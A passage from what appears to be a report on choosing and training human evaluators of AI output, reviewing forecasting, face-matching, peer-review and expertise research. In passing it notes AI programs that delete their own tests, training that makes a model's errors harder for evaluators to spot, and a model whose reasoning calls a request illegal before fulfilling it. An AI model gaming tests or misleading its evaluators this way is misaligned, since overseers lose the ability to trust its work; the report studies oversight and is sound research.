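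Horowitz and colleagues tried to isolate how much elite teams themselves improved accuracy. They used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Forecasters who barely made the top 2% were hardly better than those who barely missed it, but only those who made it were invited to join an elite team. In the second year, the invitation improved accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035), about half the distance between Mellers and colleagues' 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The estimate includes people who declined the invitation, so that the keener people who accepted would not inflate the result.

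This is good evidence that the invitation helped, but the invitation brought several things at once. Elite team members got excellent colleagues, a flattering title and probability training if they had not already received it. Those who just missed out continued under various conditions, some of them alone. The estimate also applies only to people near the cut-off, who were already very good, so an organisation cannot use it to predict how the same treatment would affect average evaluators.

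Discussion was more evenly shared in elite teams, where the most talkative member typically posted three to six times as many explanations as the average member. In the other teams, the ratio was eight or more on about half the questions. Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, although accuracy levelled off once about 40% of members commented. The causation could run either way, since people may comment more when they have something useful to say.

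### Time and revision

Superforecasters also worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams.

Mellers and colleagues found that among ordinary forecasters too, accuracy correlated most strongly with how often people revised a forecast (0.49). The correlation was 0.30 for time spent on a question before forecasting, 0.30 for belonging to a team, 0.23 for scores on a pattern-puzzle test of reasoning ability, about 0.2 for scores on two tests of political knowledge, and 0.17 for training. All the predictors together, including open-mindedness, gave a multiple correlation of 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

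The figure for revision partly reflects the scoring, because someone who changes a forecast when the news changes will have a better daily average than someone who leaves it alone. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, the benefit of revising disappeared, but the other associations remained strong. The researchers did not assign anyone to think for longer, and people who spent more time may have been more interested or better informed to begin with. The correlation of 0.30 therefore does not show what an extra ten minutes would achieve.

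### Combining the forecasts

The scores so far are for individual forecasters. For its official entries, the project combined its forecasters' estimates, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. It made this last adjustment because each person knows only some of the relevant facts, so their average tends to be too close to 50%. AI Impacts reports that these entries beat the control group, a plain average of ordinary forecasters, by more than 60%. They also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25–30%.

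*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's win to training, incentives for careful thinking in teams and markets, elite teams, and better ways of combining forecasts. Selecting skilled forecasters probably accounts for much of the win, since individual superforecasters did almost as well as the combined entries, and the combining formula helped ordinary forecasters most. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that crowds of top forecasters beat crowds of weaker forecasters that were three times as large. This advantage was much larger than the difference between using a prediction market and asking people for probabilities. Atanasov (2023) also cites evidence that the skill of a crowd's members may matter more than the method of collecting or combining their forecasts.

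### Most of the improvement was less noise

Two groups can improve by the same amount for different reasons. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) develop a model to separate three of these reasons. They introduce it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters predict the chance of two heads.

A forecaster who knows nothing about how two fair coin tosses landed should say there is a 25% chance that both were heads. One who learns the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary with the truth, and the model calls this information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% when they know nothing, which is too high on average, and this error is bias. Suppose another forecaster hears the results of two tosses but doesn't realise that one of them is irrelevant.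 They will say 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Their forecasts are right on average, but some of the variation comes from the irrelevant toss, and this part is noise. The variance of their forecasts is 0.1875 and the covariance with the outcome is 0.0625, so the noise is the difference, 0.125.

For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine a hidden quantity Z\* that sums up everything relevant, with the event happening if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster acts on an imperfect impression of it, Z. Then

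bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The three components interact, so the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they change. The researchers therefore averaged over all six possible orders. The table gives the percentage by which each change lowered the comparison group's Brier score.

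| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Teams instead of working alone, untrained | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Teams instead of working alone, trained | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 |

Nearly all the benefit of training came from reducing noise, although it was meant to correct biases. Teams and selection also worked mainly by reducing noise, but lower bias and better information contributed more than they did with training. Superforecasters seem to have owed their accuracy more to consistency than to picking up subtle clues, the skill earlier accounts had praised.

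Some of this result follows from how the model defines its terms. Bias means a general tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. Most groups did show such a bias, because they overestimated the chance of change, and change happened on only about 19% of the questions. But the model counts overconfidence as noise, so training that corrects overconfidence will appear to reduce noise. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise term might include effects their model leaves out, although their checks on simulated data make this less likely. Even so, the result suggests that people can make better use of what they already know without learning much new.

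The gains from training and averaging seem to partly overlap. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. An organisation that already averages many people's judgements will probably gain less from training those people than their individual scores suggest, because averaging has already removed some of the noise that training would reduce.

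### How much carries over to judging AI

The forecasters saw an updated score whenever a question closed, and evaluators of AI often lack such feedback. Mellers and colleagues contrast the forecasters' scoring with the work of intelligence analysts, who often make vague forecasts that nobody can score. An evaluator who approves a long report or a large change to a program is usually in the analysts' position. Planted errors and slower checks can supply only part of the missing feedback. Forecasting also gets much worse when outcomes are distant. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

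A more serious difference is that training an AI system can make its output harder to judge in just the places where evaluators are weak, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming study. World events can be hard to predict, but they do not adapt to forecasters' weaknesses in that way, and nobody designed the tournament questions to fool forecasters. Halving the Brier score on world events therefore gives no reason to expect evaluators to miss half as many of a model's errors.

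Reference classes illustrate the problem. An evaluator can usefully ask how often a model has been wrong on similar tasks, and knowing that the answer is 20% will make them less inclined to trust a fluent argument. But the figure may be out of date as soon as a new model arrives, and it doesn't identify which outputs are faulty. In a planted-error test, knowing the figure would mostly change the evaluator's readiness to object and do little to improve d′.

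Noise reduction may also be worth less here. In Satopää and colleagues' model, errors that evaluators share could count as noise if they raise verdicts on some items and lower them on others, but voting does not remove these errors. Their breakdown does not show how much of the improvement came from reducing shared noise and how much from reducing each person's own inconsistency. If evaluators generally lean towards approval, that lean is a bias, and training hardly reduced bias.

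An organisation loses more of the benefit if it collects only yes-or-no verdicts. An evaluator who is 95% sure that a wrong answer is right gets a Brier score of 1.81, and one who is 80% sure gets a much better score of 1.28, but both would approve the answer. However, forecasters with better Brier scores also tended to be on the right side of 50% more often (the correlation was 0.89). An organisation can keep more of the benefit by asking for probabilities and sending doubtful items to a second evaluator.

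Revising a forecast as news comes in is the habit most closely tied to accuracy. It has only a loose counterpart in evaluation, because a finished proof or program does not change while it is being checked. Evaluators have to find new evidence themselves, by running another test or looking up a source, and must know which test would be revealing.

Selecting people on past results looks like the most promising method to copy, because it doesn't require anyone to understand why some people are better. Leaderboards need some care, though, because superforecasters gave forecasts too close to zero in the last ten days or so of a question, and Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were gambling for first place. The larger uncertainty is whether a good record lasts. The year-to-year correlation of 0.65 comes from a tournament that kept asking the same broad kind of question. An organisation could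 measure its own correlation by scoring the same evaluators on one model's errors and then on its successor's. If the correlation were low, it would have to select evaluators again for every new model.

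## Choosing the evaluators

Few evaluators come with a record of how often they are right, so an organisation that wants to select on past accuracy has to test candidates itself. It gives them items with known answers, keeps the best scorers, and retests those on new items before relying on them, because any top score is partly luck.

### Selecting on one set and confirming on another

Suppose 100 candidates each judge 20 items as sound or faulty by guessing. About two will get 15 or more right and look talented, but on a new set they will average 10, like everyone else. Real candidates differ in ability as well as luck, so top scorers usually fall only part of the way back toward the average, an effect called regression to the mean. As in the calculation for superforecasters, someone who scored s standard deviations above the mean on the first test should score about r × s standard deviations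 above it on the second, where r is the correlation between the two tests.

Face matching is a good task for estimating r, because the researcher knows which photographs show the same person. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018), 114 students compared an applicant's photograph with similar faces picked out by software, as passport officers do. They also took standard tests of face matching and face memory. When they repeated the passport task a week later with new faces, their scores correlated at 0.60 with their first scores, but at only 0.46 with the matching test and 0.41 with the memory test.

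The ten best of 114 people on a test average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With these correlations, an organiser who chose them by the passport task could expect them to average about 1.1 above the mean a week later, compared with 0.7 or 0.8 if the organiser used a standard test. Balsdon and colleagues call the gains from standard tests "surprisingly modest". For evaluators of AI, the lesson is to test candidates on the work they will do, using output from the model they will judge.

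An organiser who can't test candidates a second time can split the items from a single session instead. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy* identified the best of three readers of spinal scans on a random 70% of the images and kept the rest for checking. This removes luck with particular items, but it can't show whether someone was just having a good day.

Stricter selection also helps. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, gave three online face tests to 1,600 Australian police staff. Only 15 scored more than 1.7 standard deviations above the norm on all three, while 54 had an average above that line. In a later test like the passport task, those who met the strict rule and returned got 73% right, while the larger group, which included them, got 65%. Both groups were only partly better than students at matching bodies with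 the face hidden, and no better at remembering where they had first seen a face. Likewise, a good record at finding mistakes in proofs may be a poor guide to skill at checking laboratory protocols.

Selecting evaluators who agree with one another needs less ground truth, but it removes only careless raters, not errors that the raters share. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened 200 online workers for judging summaries of documents. Nearly a third failed a simple attention check, and only 12 got through both a short test and an hour of rating. The screening cost $514, or about $43 for each worker kept. The 12 agreed well with one another but matched expert judgements less closely than Zhang and colleagues had hoped.

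### Subject knowledge

GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows how much subject knowledge can matter. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and tried to make the answers impossible to find by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled outsiders got 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access.

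The gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in scores, because guessing alone earns 25%. A person who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. A score of 65% then means knowing 53% of the answers, and 34% means knowing 12%, so half an hour of searching was far from a substitute for a scientific education.

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) no longer tests new models because the scores have saturated. The experts' 65% can't be fairly compared with these scores, because it covers all 448 questions and Diamond includes only questions that the experts checking them answered correctly. Still, a specialist who overrules a model with this record will often replace a right answer with a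 wrong one. Subject knowledge is more useful on longer work, where Epoch's staff could still recognise a badly designed experiment.

### Familiarity with AI output

Knowing a subject and knowing how models write are separate skills. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked annotators to distinguish magazine and newspaper articles from ones AI models had written under the same headlines. Four annotators who did not use AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written (d′ of roughly 0.1), yet they were quite confident. Five who often used AI for writing or editing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.3). None of them had any training or feedback.

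Selection explains some of this difference. Russell and colleagues found one of the five in a pilot, then recruited ten more people who wrote or edited professionally and often used AI. In a trial of five difficult articles, five of the ten recruits judged at least four correctly, and four of those then judged at least 54 of 60 articles correctly. Someone guessing would pass the short trial 19% of the time but would almost never pass the long one. Most of the recruits failed at one stage or the other, so frequent AI use was a good reason to test someone but did not ensure that they would be good at the task.

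The chosen five then judged a confirmation set of 240 new articles. Their majority vote was wrong about one of these, and about none of the 60 used in selection. Some of the new articles came from a different company's model, and some were ones that Russell and colleagues had paraphrased. Others came from o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. For the last batch, o1-Pro had instructions to avoid the clues the annotators said they looked for. The vote did well partly because the annotators noticed different things, such as stock names, unnatural quotations or a lack of specific detail.

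One annotator did far worse than the vote suggests, catching every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by o1-Pro and none of the disguised ones. The other four still caught at least 87%. The weaker annotator had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. A confirmation test on the older models alone would not have revealed this annotator's weakness.

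Spotting AI authorship is a different skill from spotting errors, and Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy. Familiarity with AI writing might help evaluators distrust a fluent style, but this experiment can't show that it does. Subject knowledge alone does not enable people to spot AI authorship either. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction were not significantly better than chance at identifying AI-written abstracts from their own field.

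### General ability

Employers have long tested for general intelligence, which helps somewhat. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how well various measures predict performance across many jobs. The last column below multiplies each correlation by 1.75, because the top tenth of candidates score 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on average.

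| Measure | Correlation with job performance | Expected gain from taking the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| General mental ability | 0.23 to 0.31 | 0.40 to 0.54 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Job performance covers much more than accurate judgement, and the correlations vary widely between workplaces. Still, measures tied to the job usually predict performance better than general ones, which fits the passport results. A planted-error test is essentially a work sample. General ability probably matters more when an organisation is hiring people to train, because it can learn little about beginners from a test of job knowledge.

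Some general skills are more relevant to the evaluation task than others. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people judged whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. Those with better numeracy and more statistical expertise tended to be more accurate. The researchers found no such relationship for education, publications or experience. All of these results come from exploratory analysis.

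### Do credentials identify good judges?

Credentials are some guide to accuracy. Chatterjee, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of a Simulated Case-Based Measurement of Physician Diagnostic Performance*, found that senior doctors diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than junior doctors and medical students did. The GPQA experts were also far more accurate than the outsiders. But both studies compared people with very different levels of training, and credentials are much less useful for ranking people who are all qualified.

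White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested officers in Sydney who had been in the job for almost nine years on average. When students came to their desks with photo ID, the officers accepted 14% of the false photographs. On a standard matching test they scored 79%, against 81% for the general population. Years of service did not predict accuracy on any of the tests, yet some officers made no mistakes. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, and recommend using tests to select staff.

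Peer review is closer to what evaluators of AI do. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers for a medical journal with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers within ten years of finishing their training did somewhat better than those who had finished earlier. Using all the background information to pick the better of a good and a bad review worked only 52% or 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

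That result probably understates what credentials are worth. The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did poor work, so the remaining reviewers were more alike than a fresh pool of applicants would be. The editors also rated the quality of each review, and nobody knew how many errors each manuscript contained.

In *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), 123 specialists in health, ecology and biosecurity ranked themselves and one another at six workshops, then estimated facts from their own fields that had known answers. They largely agreed about who the best experts were, and people with more experience generally ranked higher. But rank did not significantly predict accuracy in any of the workshops. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, so a weak relationship could easily have gone undetected. The average of the six correlations, weighted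 by group size, is about 0.18 in favour of the higher-ranked experts. If that is right, an organiser can learn something from reputation, but far less than from a short test.

Specialists can also be too hopeful about their own area. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers predicting whether experiments would replicate had an average Brier score of 0.61 on studies in their own specialism and a slightly better 0.52 on others. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that specialism helped.

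Expertise may change how readily a person objects without improving their ability to tell whether there is an error. In *Don't overthink it*, people looked for errors in diagrams of business processes. High-performing experts missed more errors than weaker experts, but were more often right about diagrams that had none. They would therefore be better suited to reducing false alarms than to catching rare, dangerous errors.

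Credentials are therefore useful for deciding whom to test. A doctorate in virology is a good reason to invite someone to judge answers about viruses, but it is little help in choosing among the virologists who applied.

### How much a wider search can add

If testing finds better people, testing more of them should find even better ones, but the gains shrink quickly. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that r is 0.60, as in the passport task.

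| How rare the score is | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected on a later test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

Selecting one person in a million instead of one in a thousand means searching a thousand times as many people. It adds about 1.7 standard deviations, of which 1.0 would remain on the later test. This calculation relies on skill at judging AI following a bell curve that far from the average, which nobody has checked. An easy test also could not identify such people. On the face-matching test that White and colleagues used, the average is 81% and the standard deviation is about 10 points, so a perfect score is only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and roughly one person in 28 would be at or above that level.

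Narrow fields have fewer than a thousand candidates. Suppose a field has 200 specialists and one in ten is willing to do the work. Choosing the best of those 20 means selecting at about 1.6 standard deviations above the field's average, or 1.0 on a later test. Higher pay might attract more of the 200, but training new specialists takes years.

AI companies already pay well. Mercor, which supplies them with professionals to train and grade models, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and advertises an average rate of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Contractors receive only 60–70% of what customers spend, by Sacra's figures, so an hour at $86 would cost the customer roughly $125 to $145. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour for questions suited to biology PhDs, at about two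 hours each. Some contractors make $1,000 an hour, according to the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor's 30,000 contractors include lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, so very few of them could judge the same specialised answer.

At $86 an hour, a one-hour test also costs $86,000 in pay for a thousand candidates and $86 million for a million. An organiser who can afford twice as much testing can either test twice as many people or give each person twice as many items. If r is 0.60 and is below 1 because the test has too few items, doubling the items raises the correlation with a later test to about 0.67. With 1,000 candidates, the longer test adds 0.22 standard deviations to the expected later score of the person chosen, while testing another 1,000 candidates adds 0.12. With 20 candidates, the longer test adds 0.12 and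 testing another 20 adds 0.19. If all the willing specialists in a field have already applied, the organiser can only lengthen the test.

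## Training evaluators

An organiser who has already hired the best people available can still try to improve them, but experience alone often doesn't do this. The passport officers in Sydney were no more accurate after long service. An extra year of forecasting did not significantly improve tournament forecasters, although an hour of probability training did. But chess players improve enormously with practice.

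### When practice produces skill

Kahneman and Klein tried to explain such differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgement failed, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuition served them well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but arrived at the same two conditions for skill. The work must offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is true. People must also have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise emerges only under certain conditions.

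Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition, because the price of a stock already reflects any public information that would help predict it. Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent people from learning. Poker players can't know the next card, but good bets pay off often enough for them to learn which bets are good.

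Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts' competence because they had studied different kinds of work. As Kahneman and Klein report, he found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, mathematicians and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it occurs in most professions.

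Shanteau also found that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same. An AI system's answer does not change once written, but developers keep replacing the system.

### Which evaluation tasks meet the conditions

The table applies the two conditions to some of the things evaluators judge.

| Item | Are there reliable cues? | When does the evaluator learn the right verdict? |
|---|---|---|
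| Short program with a full set of tests | Yes | Within minutes |
| Proof that a proof checker can read | Yes | Within minutes |
| Factual claim with a good source | Usually | Within an hour or so |
| Specialised medical or legal answer | Yes, for a specialist | When a better specialist checks it |
| Whether new code will be easy to maintain | Some | Months later, if ever |
| Quality of a story | Few that readers agree on | Never, apart from other readers' opinions |
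| Advice on which line of research will pay off | Very few | Years later, mixed with luck |

Code with tests is close to ideal for training evaluators. They can predict whether a program is correct, run the tests and immediately see whether they were right, perhaps dozens of times a day. But this practice teaches only what the tests cover. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, so evaluators who practised only against those tests could become very good at predicting results that are misleading about whether the code is acceptable.

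It is often unclear which verdict on a piece of writing a trainer should treat as correct. In *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark et al., 2025), annotators judged AI models' comments on short stories. The researchers had deliberately damaged many of the stories, for example by deleting a sentence or swapping two. Even so, the annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.33 on whether a comment had detected the problem and 0.40 on whether following a suggestion would improve the story. A trainer could tell trainees which sentence was missing, but could not say with the same authority whether a suggestion was good.

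Long-range research advice fails both conditions. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting nearly impossible because large historical developments are too complex, and the course of a research field may be similar. Even if some cues exist, an evaluator who approves a ten-year plan sees one result after ten years and never finds out what the rejected plans would have produced, so a career is too short to learn much from the results.

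Evaluators with fractionated expertise are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, and their skill at the tasks in the upper rows of the table can make them overconfident about those in the lower rows. Someone who has become good at judging short programs may feel just as sure about the design of a large system. Kahneman and Klein point out that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill, so confidence is a poor guide to where a person's skill ends. An organiser should therefore measure training gains separately for each kind of task.

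### The dispute over deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues made the best-known claim for practice in 1993. They argued that differences in deliberate practice, meaning structured activity designed specifically to improve performance, largely explain differences in performance, without any need to assume that talent is scarce. They reported that the best violinists at a music academy had practised for an average of more than 10,000 hours by age 20, compared with about 7,800 for good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished group.

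Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald tested this claim in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014) by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They calculated the share of the variance in performance that practice explains, which is the square of the correlation between the two. An average correlation of 0.35, for example, means that practice explains about 12% of the variance. They later corrected their figures, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the corrected figures.

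| Field | Share explained, as first published | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

Evaluators belong with the professions, where practice seems to explain almost none of the variance in performance, though that estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only seven results covering 321 people. Comparing tasks by how predictable they are is more informative. In the original analysis, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in the air. This fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition, that the environment be regular enough to predict.

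Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that most of this was not deliberate practice. They define deliberate practice as requiring a qualified teacher who works with the learner individually and sets a goal the learner can picture. The learner must then get immediate feedback on each attempt and try again. They call solitary training without such a teacher purposeful practice, and just doing the activity, including one's job, naive practice. When they kept only studies of deliberate or purposeful practice, the share rose to 29%, or 61% after they corrected for errors in measuring practice and performance.

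Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson kept changing the definition of deliberate practice. In an earlier commentary he had rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including some of his own and several he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated that deliberate practice explained 34% of the variance in performance in chess and 30% in music. They also cite a study in which chess players took from 3,016 to 23,608 hours to become masters, a range that is hard to explain by practice alone. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* replies with a more recent chess analysis, co-written by Macnamara and Hambrick, in which practice-related variables explained over half of the variance in players' peak ratings.

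Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone planning a course for evaluators. All these percentages describe differences between people, while an organiser wants to know how much each person will improve. Suppose Ann's sensitivity (d′) rises from 0.5 to 1.5 over 100 hours of practice, and Ben's rises from 1.5 to 1.8 over 20 hours. Ann practised more and improved more, but she is still the worse evaluator, so a study that compared only their final scores would suggest that practice does harm.

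Hambrick and colleagues agree that training can greatly improve a person's performance. In an early experiment by Ericsson, a student of ordinary ability practiced for more than 200 hours and went from recalling the usual seven random digits to recalling 79. The right answer was available after every attempt, as it is when evaluators judge code that has been tested.

Whichever side is right about talent, most of an evaluator's work is what Ericsson called naive practice, which means repeating a task without working on specific weaknesses. In deliberate practice, a coach might notice that an evaluator rarely tests programs with negative numbers, give them twenty programs in which such inputs matter, reveal the answer after each verdict, and then set more.

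### Training reviewers to find planted errors

The trials closest to evaluation come from medical journals. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly divided 609 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, into three groups. They planted nine major and five minor errors in three published reports of clinical trials. All the reviewers judged the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a trial, another received a self-taught package based on the same material, and the third had no training. They got the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

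Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The table gives the averages for the other two.

| Group | Major errors found in second paper | Major errors found in third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

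Training raised the share of major errors that reviewers caught in the second paper from about 24% to 33–35%, so even trained reviewers missed about two-thirds of them. The package worked at least as well as the workshop and presumably cost much less.

By the third paper, the differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. The trained groups still found at least as many errors as before, so the training had not necessarily worn off. The untrained group found more errors than before, perhaps because the third paper's errors were easier or because these reviewers had learned something from two rounds of reviewing. People who dropped out had also found fewer errors at the start than those who stayed.

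Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten randomised trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These averages match those for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial when its two trained groups are combined. Some benefit probably lasted, though Cochrane has little confidence in the estimate.

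A bigger problem is that every test paper was badly flawed, so the trial could not measure false alarms. Suppose untrained reviewers wrongly object to 10% of sound passages. If trained reviewers did so 17% of the time, training would have left their d′ unchanged, and all the extra errors they found would come from a greater readiness to object. The reviewers' recommendations give some reason to suspect this. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third, the figures were 91% and 74%. The gap in rejection rates persisted more than the advantage in finding errors. Rejection was the right verdict on these papers, but the same tendency could lead reviewers to reject good ones.

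The errors that reviewers caught suggest what a short course can teach. In all three papers, they most often found biased randomisation, a flawed method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors related to a study's context. Biased randomisation is a standard fault that reviewers can look for in any trial, while judging context takes knowledge of the subject. Similarly, evaluators of AI could learn to look for known tricks, such as a program that deletes its own tests, more easily than they could learn to notice that an experiment answers the wrong question.

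Other ways of training reviewers have done no better. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) randomly assigned senior mentors to some new reviewers at an emergency medicine journal for their first three reviews. Over four years and 490 reviews, the mentoring did not improve quality. Two other trials at the same journal tested feedback, but according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers received only a copy of the editor's rating of their review. A reviewer who learns that a review scored 3 out of 5 still doesn't know which errors they missed. These two trials therefore provide little evidence about the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

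They also don't show what a longer course would achieve. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier evidence linking extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviews, and suggest trying a course longer than a one-day workshop but shorter than a year. But that evidence is observational, and Callaham and Tercier found that training in critical appraisal did not predict better reviews.

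Participants' opinions of a course are also a poor measure of its value. About four in five of those who took the training expected their reviews to improve. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of at least 0.4 on a five-point scale of review quality would matter to editors. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored only 0.29 higher than the untrained group, and the workshop group only 0.16 higher.

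Small gains can still be worthwhile for people who evaluate all day. Untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial took about 109 minutes per paper, so an eight-hour workshop takes as long as 4.4 reviews, in which they would find about nine major errors. If trained reviewers find 0.83 more errors per paper, they make up for those nine after about 11 papers. If they find only 0.47 more, as on the third paper, it takes 20. A volunteer reviewer might need years to review that many, while a full-time evaluator would need only a week.

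### Examples that taught nothing useful

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried something similar with AI output in a small study, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They showed seven computer science graduate students, who already worked with language models, harmful requests and the reasoning a model had written before answering each one. The students predicted whether the final answer would be safe (usually a refusal) or unsafe. One group received 100 examples labelled with the correct outcome, and the other received only instructions. Both then judged the same 60 test items.

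The group with examples was right 76% of the time, and the group without them 78%. With seven people split between two groups, the difference means very little. Scores also varied by seven or eight percentage points within each group, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of around ten points. Chan and colleagues do not say whether they assigned people at random. Up to 75% of the items in their datasets were unsafe, so someone who always answered "unsafe" might have scored about as well as either group.

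The participants' comments are more informative than the scores. One participant spent over an hour on the examples without finding a consistent strategy, while another found them intuitive enough not to consult them again. Others relied on the length of the reasoning or on words like "illegal", neither of which was consistently related to the outcome. Members of the group that had seen examples also agreed with each other less than members of the other group did (Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 versus 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is consistent with each person having picked up a different false pattern, though again the groups were tiny.

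These students read examples without practising. Nobody asked them to predict each outcome before seeing the label, so they had no chance to notice their own mistakes. One participant estimated that studying the whole set properly would take at least 12 hours.

Better practice might not have helped much either, because the written reasoning may contain few valid cues. The model sometimes wrote that a request was illegal and then fulfilled it anyway. A simple statistical classifier trained on the model's internal activity on the same 100 examples predicted the outcomes better than both the people and GPT-4.1, which saw only the text. Some of the useful information was apparently inside the model and hard to find in the text, and training people to read more carefully can't make up for that.

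### When feedback stops

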